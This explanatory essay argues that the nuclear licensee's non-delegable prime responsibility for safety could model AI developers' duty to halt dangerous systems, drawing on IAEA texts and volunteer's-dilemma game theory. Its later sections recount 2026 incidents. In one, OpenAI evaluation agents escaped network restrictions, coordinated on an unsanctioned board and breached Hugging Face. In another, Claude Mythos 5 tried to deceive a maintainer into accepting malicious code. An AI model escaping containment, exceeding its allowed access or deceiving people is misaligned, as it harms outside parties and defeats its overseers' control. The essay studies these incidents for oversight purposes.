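# The nuclear licensee's prime responsibility for safety as a model for AI developers' duty to halt

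## What the principle says

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system proves dangerous, more than one organization can usually stop it. The developer, the company that trained the model, can end a training run or withdraw the model from its customers. It also controls the weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The host, the cloud company whose computers run the model, can cut off the machines or close the account. A deployer, an organization that uses the developer's model in its own product or work, can switch off that one product. Where the law allows, a public authority can order one or more of them to act. These roles can overlap. Google, for example, trains models and also rents out cloud computers.

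Suppose a bank's customer-service agent, which runs on a developer's model in a rented data centre, starts moving customers' money without instructions. The bank notices the transfers first but cannot tell whether the fault lies in its own set-up or in the model. The developer might be able to tell, but it does not see the bank's accounts. The data centre's operator can see little more than that its processors are busy. Stopping the agent would cost each of them money, and each knows that the others could stop it too, so each has some reason to wait.

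A nuclear reactor, like an AI system, involves many parties. Governments and nuclear experts settled on a rule that gives one organization, the holder of the operating licence, the prime responsibility for safety. The licence holder cannot pass that responsibility to anyone else, and obeying the regulator is not enough to fulfil it. Whether a similar rule could settle who must halt a dangerous AI system depends a good deal on the rule's exact terms and on the duties it leaves with everyone else.

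### The parties at a reactor, and what a shutdown does

The licensee, or operating organization, is the company or public body authorized to run the plant. In most member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it is the legal entity responsible for both safety and the plant's financial and commercial obligations, according to the *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025) from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The organization that must decide whether to stop the reactor therefore also loses revenue when it stops.

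The regulator is a public body that sets safety requirements, grants the licence, inspects the plant and can order the licensee to stop. Suppliers design or build the plant, make its parts, or work on it under contract. They may know more than the licensee about a particular pump or valve, but they do not operate the plant.

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. A trip, also called a scram, ends that reaction within seconds, typically by inserting neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Automatic equipment trips the reactor when a measurement such as pressure crosses a set value, and operators can also trip it by hand.

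A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and heat the fuel as they decay. This decay heat starts at about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power, falls to a little over 1 per cent within an hour or so, and is still about half a per cent a day later. In a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, half a per cent is about 15 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel eventually if nothing carries the heat away. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the running reactors tripped as they should when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted. After a trip, the licensee must therefore still bring the plant to a safe state, a known condition in which its staff can hold it without serious danger.

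Unlike a reactor, an AI model produces no decay heat after shutdown, and its computation ends when the host cuts the power. But a halt may leave copies of the weights on other computers, half-finished tasks, and users who depended on the service, so it can also require some follow-up work.

### The wording

The main statement of the rule is in the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), which nine international organizations jointly sponsored. Principle 1 places the prime responsibility for safety on the person or organization "responsible for facilities and activities" that create radiation risks.

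The principle is not circular, because it uses "responsible" in two senses. The first is the fact of being in charge of the facility, and the second is the duty that follows from it. In paragraphs 3.3 and 3.4, the IAEA assigns the duty to whoever is in charge, then uses the name "licensee" for an organization or individual with an authorization. The licence makes the responsible party easy to identify but does not create the responsibility. According to a footnote, lacking an authorization does not exempt an operator from responsibility for safety. This footnote may matter more for AI than the main text does, because few developers hold anything like an operating licence, and on the nuclear reasoning the lack of one would not excuse them.

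Paragraph 3.5 contains the two features that give the rule its force. The licensee keeps the prime responsibility throughout the lifetime of the facility, and it cannot delegate it. Paragraph 3.6 is a list of what the licensee must do:

- establish and maintain the necessary competence;
- provide adequate training and information;
- set up procedures that maintain safety "under all conditions";
- verify the design and quality of the plant and its equipment;
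- keep radioactive material and radioactive waste under safe control.

The list requires shutdown only implicitly, through the words "under all conditions", since a licensee that cannot keep a running reactor safe must stop it to comply. More detailed standards then set the limits at which it must act. The licensee must also check what its suppliers deliver, not simply rely on their assurances. A hospital that builds a service on someone else's AI model would find this hard, because it can test the model's answers but cannot see how the developer trained it.

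In paragraph 3.10, the IAEA says the regulator needs legal authority, competence, money, staff, and independence from the licensee. It says governments and regulators have "an important responsibility" for standards and the regulatory framework, but repeats that the prime responsibility for safety rests with the licensee.

The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2010, since revised) sets out how governments must write the rule into law. Under Requirement 5, a government must expressly assign the prime responsibility for safety to the person or organization in charge of the facility. Under Requirement 6, it must also stipulate that complying with the regulator's rules does not relieve that party of its responsibility. Designers, manufacturers and contractors may have responsibilities of their own, but these never reduce the licensee's (paragraph 2.14).

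Requirement 6 probably has the most to offer AI law. Regulators write rules for the dangers they know about, but a licensee that has met every rule must still act if it discovers a danger the rules don't cover. Under an equivalent requirement for AI, a developer whose model had passed every legally required test could not use those results to justify keeping it running after seeing it behave dangerously in a way no test covered. This would close a large gap, because AI technology changes faster than the rules do. A real drawback is that developers would be less certain about what the law requires of them.

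The third document, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, is the IAEA's standard for commissioning and operation. Its Requirement 1 gives the operating organization the prime responsibility for safety in the operation of the plant. A draft revision, which the agency has sent to member states for comment, keeps the requirement and adds the words "at all stages". Under the draft, the responsibility covers activities directly or indirectly related to operation, including the supervision of suppliers and contractors. The licensee must specify contracted work in writing and approve it before it begins. Senior managers at the plant must have the authority they need to ensure safe operation.

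### From expert advice to treaty

The modern wording took shape after the explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), the accident decisively influenced the next two decades of international nuclear law. Within six months, states had negotiated and adopted two conventions on responding to accidents, one on early notification and one on assistance. A group of experts was the first to take up the question of who should prevent the next accident.

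In 1988 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA's Director General, issued *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-3). INSAG placed the "ultimate responsibility" for a plant's safety with the operating organization and added that this responsibility is "in no way diluted" by the separate activities and responsibilities of designers, suppliers, contractors, constructors and regulators. It kept the sentence in the 1999 revision, INSAG-12.

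INSAG said that nobody's role dilutes the operator's responsibility, which implies that others have roles and responsibilities too. It was ruling out the inference that the operator was less responsible because the designer was also responsible. The bank, the developer and the host in the earlier example could each draw the same inference.

INSAG wrote its principles in the present tense, as if every plant already followed them. nuceng.ca's *Whither Safety* (2009), a chapter from a reactor safety course, interprets this as a clear message to plants that did not. Some countries already had similar systems or later adopted them. A Swedish paper among the United Nations conference documents describes one in which the owner of an installation bears "the full responsibility" for safe design, construction, operation and maintenance, while the inspectorate mainly inspects and audits. INSAG-3 was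 well received. In the IAEA's *Safety principles for nuclear power plants*, INSAG reported more than 56 sets of comments from 25 countries, some of them systematic comparisons with national rules.

INSAG's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) gives the operating organization "full and formal responsibility" for the safety of its plants. It gives suppliers primary responsibility for the quality of what they deliver. Under the report, the operating organization delegates authority to the plant manager but keeps the formal responsibility. So a licensee can let its own staff make decisions without breaching the ban on delegating responsibility, but it remains responsible for the results.

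The rule entered treaty law on 17 June 1994, when states adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994; Centre for International Law text). Under Article 9, each member state must ensure that the prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation rests with the licence holder, and must take appropriate steps to see that the holder meets it. Both duties fall on the state because the treaty does not regulate companies directly. In the preamble, the parties also reaffirm that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. The two statements are compatible because the state answers to other states for having a working system, while the licensee answers under national law for the plant.

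The Convention binds its parties, but the obligations are light and there are no fines. Its parties described it as an "incentive Convention" and as a commitment to fundamental principles, with detailed standards left to guidance. Each party reports on what it has done, and the others review the report at meetings no more than three years apart.

The obligation is firmer inside the European Union. *Convention on nuclear safety* (1999), published by the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), contains Article 9 and Euratom's own declaration on the treaty. In 2009 the Council of the European Union adopted a nuclear safety directive that requires member states to ensure that the licence holder has the prime responsibility and cannot delegate it. A 2014 amendment extended that responsibility to the activities of contractors and subcontractors whose work might affect safety. The European Commission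 can take a member state to the Court of Justice for failing to carry out a directive.

The IAEA's standards are mostly advisory. Under the preface to the *Fundamental Safety Principles*, the principles bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. States may otherwise adopt them at their discretion, and many do. INSAG's reports are expert opinion and are not binding. The rule therefore binds a licensee through national law and the terms of its licence. An international agreement on AI with a provision like Article 9 would likewise oblige governments to name a responsible party, and nothing would change for developers until governments did so.

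### Prime, but not sole

The official texts leave designers and regulators with safety duties of their own, though some accounts come close to calling the licensee's responsibility undivided. *Whither Safety* makes plant safety fundamentally the operator's responsibility, "not the designer and not the regulator". This is fair as a teaching point about who must run the plant carefully, but taken literally it would remove the others' duties. "Full" responsibility, the word used in the Swedish paper and in INSAG's 1991 report, need not mean exclusive responsibility either, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same child.

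The official texts leave considerable responsibility with parties other than the licensee. In paragraph 3.5 of the *Fundamental Safety Principles*, the IAEA recognizes that designers, manufacturers, constructors, employers and contractors have "legal, professional or functional responsibilities" for safety. Governments must control radiation sources for which no other organization has responsibility, including lost, stolen or abandoned "orphan" sources. Stolen model weights would raise a similar question about who must control them. In some circumstances a government or an employer may even assume the responsibility for safety.

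The Convention also requires states to have laws that provide for the suspension, modification or revocation of licences (Article 7). Under Article 6, if a plant that existed when the treaty took effect needs a safety upgrade that cannot be made, the state should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. The timing may take account of the country's energy supply and of social, environmental and economic effects. A slow, planned closure like this is a political decision as well as a technical one, and the treaty does not leave it to the licensee alone.

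American law divides responsibility similarly. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and plant operators "share the responsibility" for safe operation. The NRC issues regulations, licenses and inspects plants, and requires action where necessary. Operators have the primary responsibility for running the plants safely in accordance with their licences. The NRC can order a shutdown if an operator is not meeting its licence conditions and the plant poses an undue risk to the public. The report concerned Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose owner had asked to delay a shutdown for inspection.

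Everyone has duties, but "prime" responsibility means that the licensee must act on a danger without waiting for the regulator's order or the supplier's advice, and cannot defend a failure to act by showing that someone else failed too. Nor can a regulator that knows of an undue risk decline to use its powers because the licensee should have stopped first. In the bank's case, whichever party held the prime responsibility would have to halt the agent as soon as it learned of the transfers, even if the other two had done nothing. If that party were the developer, the bank still could not leave the agent running until the developer called.

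## Why one party is given the prime responsibility

If nobody stops the bank's agent, the bank, the developer and the host can each truthfully say that the others could have stopped it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about the modern state, where so many officials contribute to decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

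*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will," which is common in large organizations. If it clears one person, it clears everyone else who could say the same, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore rejects the excuse, but this only helps to assign blame afterwards, and even that can be difficult. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to judge individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission.

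Thompson's remedy is to name the responsible people in advance and define their duties precisely. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. Thompson was writing about people who oversee the design of organizations, but the reasoning applies fairly well to companies deciding whether to stop a machine.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Naming a party in advance can also change what the parties do. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game that shows why. Suppose that N parties can each stop a dangerous system. If at least one does, every party gains b, but each party that stops it loses c, which is smaller than b. A party that stops the system therefore ends up with b − c, while a party that leaves it to someone else ends up with b. If nobody acts, they all get nothing.

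A party on its own will act, because b − c is positive. With two or more parties, each would prefer that another acted. The game has N stable outcomes, each with exactly one party acting. That party would lose by not acting, and the others have no reason to join in. But if the parties are identical and cannot talk to each other, they have no way to pick one of these outcomes.

In the remaining equilibrium, which is symmetric, every party waits with the same probability, q, and none can do better by changing its behaviour. Acting is worth b − c for certain. Waiting is worth b if at least one of the other N − 1 parties acts and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium the two are equal, so q^(N−1) = c/b. The chance that all N parties wait is therefore q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

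If acting costs a quarter of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.25, the results are as follows.

| Number of parties | Chance that a given party waits | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 86% | 21.4% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 25% |

Each new party adds another chance that someone will act, but it also makes the others more inclined to wait, and the second effect is larger. The parties don't gain from waiting either, since, as Diekmann pointed out, each can expect no more than the b − c it would get by acting.

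A rule that names one party selects one of the N stable outcomes. If everyone knows that the developer must act, the developer can no longer count on the bank or the host to do so, and it would rather bear the burden c of acting than lose b. In the three-party game, the chance that nobody acts falls from 12.5 per cent to zero, without any penalty for failing to act.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that all the parties face the same burdens and benefits, know that the danger is real, and can each end it alone. They also depend on the parties deciding once, without communicating or knowing what the others have done. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) relaxes the assumption that every volunteer has to perform the task, and finds that even when only one does, the chance that nobody acts still grows with the number of players.

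Communication matters more, because Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players could communicate freely. A bank, a developer and a host can telephone each other, but the agent keeps moving money while they talk, and they may disagree about whose fault it is or whether anything is wrong. A rule set in advance at least spares them the argument about who should act.

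Experiments support part of the theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, which contradicts the theory. In Kopányi-Peuker's *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), 648 people played the game once for a benefit of 10 euros. All 16 groups of 15 or more people had at least one volunteer. Of the groups of three, 67 per cent had one when volunteering cost 5 euros, and 41 per cent when it cost 8.

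So the claim that inaction becomes more likely as groups grow is doubtful for real people. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because usually only three or four parties can stop a particular system, and it was the small groups that failed to act. The large groups were also wasteful. In a group of 103 people, about 22 paid for something that one of them could have provided.

### The party that can stop most cheaply

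The theory so far gives a reason to name someone, but no reason to choose the operator. One answer is that the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, a party legal economists call the cheapest cost avoider. Society then spends less to reach any given level of safety, and the parties can share the expense through their prices and contracts.

Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, tested with 301 students in Mannheim whether the person who can most easily prevent a harm will do so without a rule assigning the task. He first showed that the equilibrium in which players choose at random gives an absurd result when acting is harder for some players than for others. It predicts that if three people see someone drowning and only one can swim, the swimmer is the least likely to jump in. Players choose at random only when acting and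 waiting are equally attractive, and the swimmer would gain so much by acting that waiting could be as attractive only if he strongly expected the others to help.

The students behaved more sensibly than the equilibrium predicted, at least in pairs. When acting cost one player 10 points and the other 50, for a benefit of 100, only 5 per cent of the low-cost players left the job to the other, compared with 81 per cent of the high-cost players. In equilibrium, 50 per cent of the low-cost players and 10 per cent of the high-cost players would have done so.

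In pairs where acting cost one player 40 and the other 50, 33 per cent of the low-cost players waited, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The pattern reversed in groups of five with one player at 40 and four at 50, where 70 per cent of the low-cost players waited, compared with 44 per cent of the others. Being the obvious candidate apparently prompted players to act when they had one other person to rely on, but not when they had four. The experiment involved small sums and a modest difference in costs, so it is limited evidence about companies. Still, it suggests that a law should name the cheapest avoider instead of trusting that party to come forward.

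The cost of prevention includes the cost of finding out that something is wrong. A reactor's licensee has the control room, the measurements and the trained staff, so it can usually detect a danger and act on it more cheaply than anyone else. With AI, different companies may hold these advantages, so the cheapest avoider may depend on where the fault is. The bank can switch off its own agent at little cost. But if the fault is in the model, thousands of other customers may be exposed to it, and the developer can withdraw the model from all of them at once. The host can cut the power quickly, but it can't tell which job is dangerous, so it may also shut down much harmless work.

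### When the named party would rather not stop

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that whoever acts gains more than they lose by acting. This is often untrue of an operator deciding whether to stop, because it earns money by running. Stopping may benefit the public a great deal and the operator much less.

Suppose a halt would cost the responsible company 10 million dollars in lost revenue and other expenses, and avoiding the accident is worth 4 million to it. Stopping would leave it 6 million worse off than carrying on, and naming it as the responsible party doesn't change that. The government could add a penalty for failing to stop. If the company has a 30 per cent chance of paying a penalty F, carrying on costs it 0.3 × F on average. To offset the 6 million, F must be at least 20 million. In general, the minimum penalty is (c − b)/p, where c is the cost of halting, b is the value to the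 company of avoiding the accident, and p is the chance of being penalized.

If p, the chance of detection, falls to 10 per cent, the minimum penalty rises to 60 million. Better inspection can therefore substitute for larger fines, and it has to when a company is too small to pay a large one. A duty to compensate victims can also make carrying on more expensive. An AI developer's fear of losing customers to rivals would raise c, the cost of halting, and the penalty would have to rise with it.

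The calculation assumes that the company knows the odds and cares only about money. Real managers may also care about their reputations or other people's safety, so a smaller penalty might be enough. But they may persuade themselves that the danger is small, and then even a larger penalty might fail.

Giving the duty to an independent body would avoid relying on a party that profits from ignoring it, but an outside agency usually lacks detailed knowledge of the organization. In Thompson's account, overseers need both knowledge and independence, and having one makes it harder to have the other. Detailed knowledge of an organization comes largely from working inside it, and the people who have it tend to depend on the organization or on friends there. An operator has this knowledge but lacks independence.

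The nuclear arrangement places the duty on the operator, with an independent regulator overseeing it. This seems better suited to dangers that develop quickly, because the regulator may learn of them too late. It works only if penalties are large and likely enough to make the operator comply. Otherwise, the duty has little practical effect.

### Several layers and one duty

Even a well-chosen operator can fail, so nuclear safety also relies on defence in depth. The IAEA describes this in paragraph 3.31 of its principles as consecutive and independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before anyone was harmed, so no single technical, human or organizational failure should be enough. The levels include sound design, automatic protection systems, operating procedures and plans for managing an accident.

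This sounds like an argument for having as many parties as possible ready to stop a reactor, but the volunteer's dilemma seems to count against that. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar worry about guards. After September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more of them at American nuclear sites, but Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure.

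One reason to give a single party the prime responsibility is what Sagan called "social shirking". Two guards, unlike two pumps, are aware of each other, so each may relax and rely on the other. Extra protection can also encourage people to take more risks, which is how Sagan interpreted the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle was destroyed.

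The failure of both seals is a common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers, and each extra guard slightly raises the chance of hiring one. AI oversight could have a similar weakness if the host, the deployer and the regulator all rely on the developer's own test results, because one bad test can then mislead all four.

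Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a warning but had not shown that sites should avoid adding guards. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 5 per cent of its current level, the force soon becomes almost completely effective as it grows. Bunn found no public data for deciding which assumption is right. He also noted that extra guards could make each guard more reliable, since people who expect to win are less likely to run away.

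In a simulation reported in *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) found that common-mode error was a more serious problem than shirking. Because insiders could infiltrate the guard force, adding guards could reduce security. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they test Sagan's logic but do not measure how real guards behave.

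A simple example gives a rough idea of how much an operator would have to shirk for a backup to be harmful. Suppose an operator working alone fails to stop in 10 out of 100 dangerous situations, and a regulator independently misses a fifth of the operator's failures. Both then fail in 2 cases. If the operator relaxes because the regulator is there, and fails in 30 cases, both fail in 6, which is still better than 10. The operator would have to fail in more than 50 cases before the regulator's presence did more harm than good. But if the same faulty data would mislead both of them in 5 cases, they would fail in at least those 5, however diligent they were otherwise.

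Independence between the layers therefore probably matters more than their number. After the Fukushima accident, INSAG's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017) applied this idea to institutions, describing industry, the regulator and the wider set of stakeholders as three independent layers. The IAEA finding it cited describes a common-mode error among institutions, in which organizations in Japan shared a basic assumption that their plants were safe and so tended not to challenge the level of safety.

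INSAG gave the three layers different jobs. The operating organization has the primary responsibility for safety, and the regulator has the primary responsibility for independent oversight. Defence in depth is compatible with a single prime duty because the operating organization must stop the plant when necessary, even though many others are also allowed to stop it.

The penalty also has to apply when the regulator stops the system in time and nobody is hurt. In the earlier example, a halt ordered by the regulator would cost the company the same 10 million as a voluntary one. If the company is certain that the regulator will step in before an accident, waiting gains it only the revenue it earns until the order arrives, say 1 million. A 30 per cent chance of a 20 million penalty would outweigh that gain, because it costs the company 6 million on average. But if the penalty applied only after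 an accident, the company would expect to avoid it and would still gain by waiting.

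## Who counts as the operator

Making one party responsible helps only if everyone knows who it is before something goes wrong. The operator of a nuclear plant is easy to identify because its name is on the licence. If the bank's agent did serious damage, there would probably be no licence to check, and a court might have to determine afterwards who had been operating it.

### How a licence identifies the operator

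Under *SSG-12 Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, the IAEA's guide for regulators, a licence applicant should give its name and address, and disclose the ownership structure if a foreign person or company controls the plant. Before granting a licence, the regulator should confirm that the applicant has the staff, managers, organization and resources to meet its safety obligations. The regulator should also have the power to check, then and later, that the licensee and its contractors are competent.

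These checks make it hard for a company to put the licence in the name of a subsidiary with no engineers and no money. A large AI company could try the same thing, since it may employ staff, rent computers and sign customer contracts through different legal entities. A licence would be worthless if it named an entity that could not itself end a training run.

A licensee that sells its plant does not automatically pass on its responsibility. Where national law allows a licence to be transferred, the IAEA recommends requiring the regulator's authorization, which may carry conditions. The awkward case for AI is a bankrupt developer, whose weights may be its most valuable asset and whose creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. Under the nuclear rule, the buyer would first have to satisfy the regulator that it could keep the model safe.

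A licensee should keep prime responsibility for safety after losing its operating licence, unless the regulator specifies otherwise, and after a fixed-term licence expires, unless the site has left regulatory control. An operator that never had a licence should bear it too. This is sensible because the end of a licence does not make the fuel less radioactive. A regulator that revoked an AI developer's licence would likewise want the developer to keep guarding the model weights.

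When the operator is part of the state, the IAEA requires the branch of government that runs the plant to be clearly distinct from the branches that regulate it, and effectively independent of them. "One licensee" means one for each installation, so a single site with several installations may have several licensees. Licensees whose installations share safety features need arrangements to ensure that the sharing does not compromise overall safety.

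British law is stricter than the IAEA's guide on some of these points. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, only a corporate body can hold a nuclear site licence, and it cannot transfer the licence, so a new operator has to apply for its own. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the licensee to control activities on its site, including contractors' work. Its guidance uses the term "intelligent customer" for a licensee that knows what it needs from a contractor, can supervise the work, and can judge whether the result is safe.

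Control in this sense is different from ownership. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, owns the Sellafield site in north-west England, but Sellafield Ltd holds the licence. A private consortium owned the shares in Sellafield Ltd from 2008 to 2016, and the company remained the licensee throughout.

### A test of control for AI

If no licence names the operator, one has to ask who is actually in charge. The nuclear texts suggest a test with three parts: which organization decides whether the system runs, which can see what it is doing, and which can stop it without anyone else's agreement. At a power station, the licensee meets all three parts. No AI law has to adopt this test, but it is a fair reading of what "in control of its site" would mean for a model.

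The test for who counts as the operator must be based on the control an organization took on when it started the system. If it were based only on the control the organization still had at the time of an accident, an operator could escape responsibility by losing control. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi, for example, remained responsible for the three reactors it lost control of.

In most training runs, the operator is clearly the developer. It chooses the data and the tasks, starts the run, watches its progress and can end it at any time, even if it rents the computers. The developer would therefore be the licensee, and its responsibility would have to begin with training, well before the model goes on sale. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident describes an agent (a model working through a long task with computer tools) that was given a task during training that it could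 not complete without the internet. On 8 May it tried to get around its network restrictions and failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded.

The operator is harder to identify if two companies train a model together, or if one company designs the run and another carries it out. Each may be able to stop the run, so both would count as operators under the test. A licence would solve this fairly easily by requiring the companies to choose one operator beforehand.

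### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The operator should be easiest to identify when a developer uses agents internally. The developer made the model, set the task, runs the agents and keeps the records, so nobody else is a plausible licensee. The July incident involved agents of this kind, and OpenAI took a long time to stop them.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with an evaluation called ExploitGym. It ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents used an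 unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The main dates come from OpenAI and Hugging Face, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
| 5 July | While investigating an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service. They take it offline. |
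| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion and responded to it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about activity on its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs. |
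| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection with the Hugging Face intrusion and informs the company. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to the police. It could not stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers, and it did not know whose they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's public announcement came five days later. In the meantime, on 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

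OpenAI could halt the agents but did not know about the harm. Hugging Face knew about it but could not halt them, and other businesses whose services the agents used were in much the same position. OpenAI's cloud providers could presumably have cut off the machines, but they had no obvious reason to.

OpenAI began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July, but more than 11 days after the agents had got back onto the internet and 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Those 22 days included a short break for repairs in early July. By the time OpenAI acted on 19 July, the attack on Hugging Face was over. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. The halt on 19 July therefore ended a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

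OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders can't easily judge how alarming the first alert looked at the time. The delay is harder to excuse after 5 July, when responders discovered that agents had taken over a service they were only supposed to use. But the leaders of the incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other. Most of this comes from OpenAI's own account, since METR's investigation did not cover how the company responded.

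Under the nuclear principle, this kind of ignorance would be a poor defence. The licensee must be competent to run its plant, which includes understanding its alarms. OpenAI reports that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, only OpenAI could have found out beforehand.

An operator also has to know what it is operating, and an AI developer is probably more likely than a reactor licensee to overlook a system that is still running. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

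Identifying OpenAI as the operator doesn't settle who inside the company decides whether to pause activity. OpenAI plans to clarify its "decision rights" for pausing during incidents.

### Models that other organizations run or change

The test works less well when a developer's model runs in a partner's cloud. If the developer only rents the machines and runs the service itself, it is still the operator, and the cloud company is a supplier. But the cloud company may also sell access to the model under its own contracts, running a copy of the weights and keeping the customer records. The cloud company then decides whether that copy runs and can stop it immediately, while the developer may need the company's cooperation to withdraw it.

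Here the test gives two answers. If the fault in the bank's agent lies in the model, the developer can withdraw the model from its own service within minutes, but two cloud partners go on running their copies while each waits for the developer to confirm that the danger is real. This is the volunteer's dilemma again. The nuclear practice of licensing installations separately offers a partial solution, in which the cloud company is the licensee for the service and the developer is the licensee for the model. Because they share the model, the two would need to agree in advance that the cloud company must stop its copy when the developer reports a fault.

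Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, also makes the operator harder to identify. If the bank fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer keeps the weights and can withdraw the fine-tuned model, while the bank chooses the examples and the use and can switch off its agent. The bank is the better candidate for operator of the agent, because it decided to let the agent move money, and the developer is the better candidate for the underlying model. If the bank has its own copy of the weights, it controls nearly everything.

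The test cannot be used to decide how much change turns one organization's model into another's. Nuclear regulators require prior review and approval of changes to a plant, depending on the nature of the change and the size of the risk. A simple measure, such as the amount of computing used, would be easier to apply but might miss the changes that matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A modest change by a deployer could therefore undo a protection that the developer's safety case depended on, and the developer might never hear of it.

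### The AISI test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI is a government research body that tests advanced models, and in July 2026 it became the operator in an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which it ran seven models a total of 122 times in its own research environment. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do.

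Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving its maintainer. GPT-5.6 Sol also went beyond the test's limits in one run. AISI found no resulting harm.

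People outside AISI were the first to obstruct the agent. A maintainer refused its code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. They could protect the project but could not stop the agent. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute ended every run within an hour of the alert. The conduct had begun on 25 July, so up to three days passed before anyone able to stop the agent knew what it was doing. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) lists human vigilance, the defences of online platforms and exhausted computing budgets among the reasons the model did not get further.

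AISI's one hour is much better than OpenAI's five and a half, but the comparison is a little unfair because AISI had 122 runs to deal with and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Both organizations took far longer to realize that they needed a serious alarm than to act on one.

Under the control test, AISI was the operator. It started the runs, had the machines and the records, and could decide on its own to stop everything. GitHub, which hosted the software project, could act against the agent's accounts on its platform. Anthropic might have been able to withdraw the model, depending on how it had supplied it, but it was not monitoring the runs. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the operator and the developer were different organizations. A licence that always fell on the developer would not have covered AISI, the organization best placed to halt the runs.

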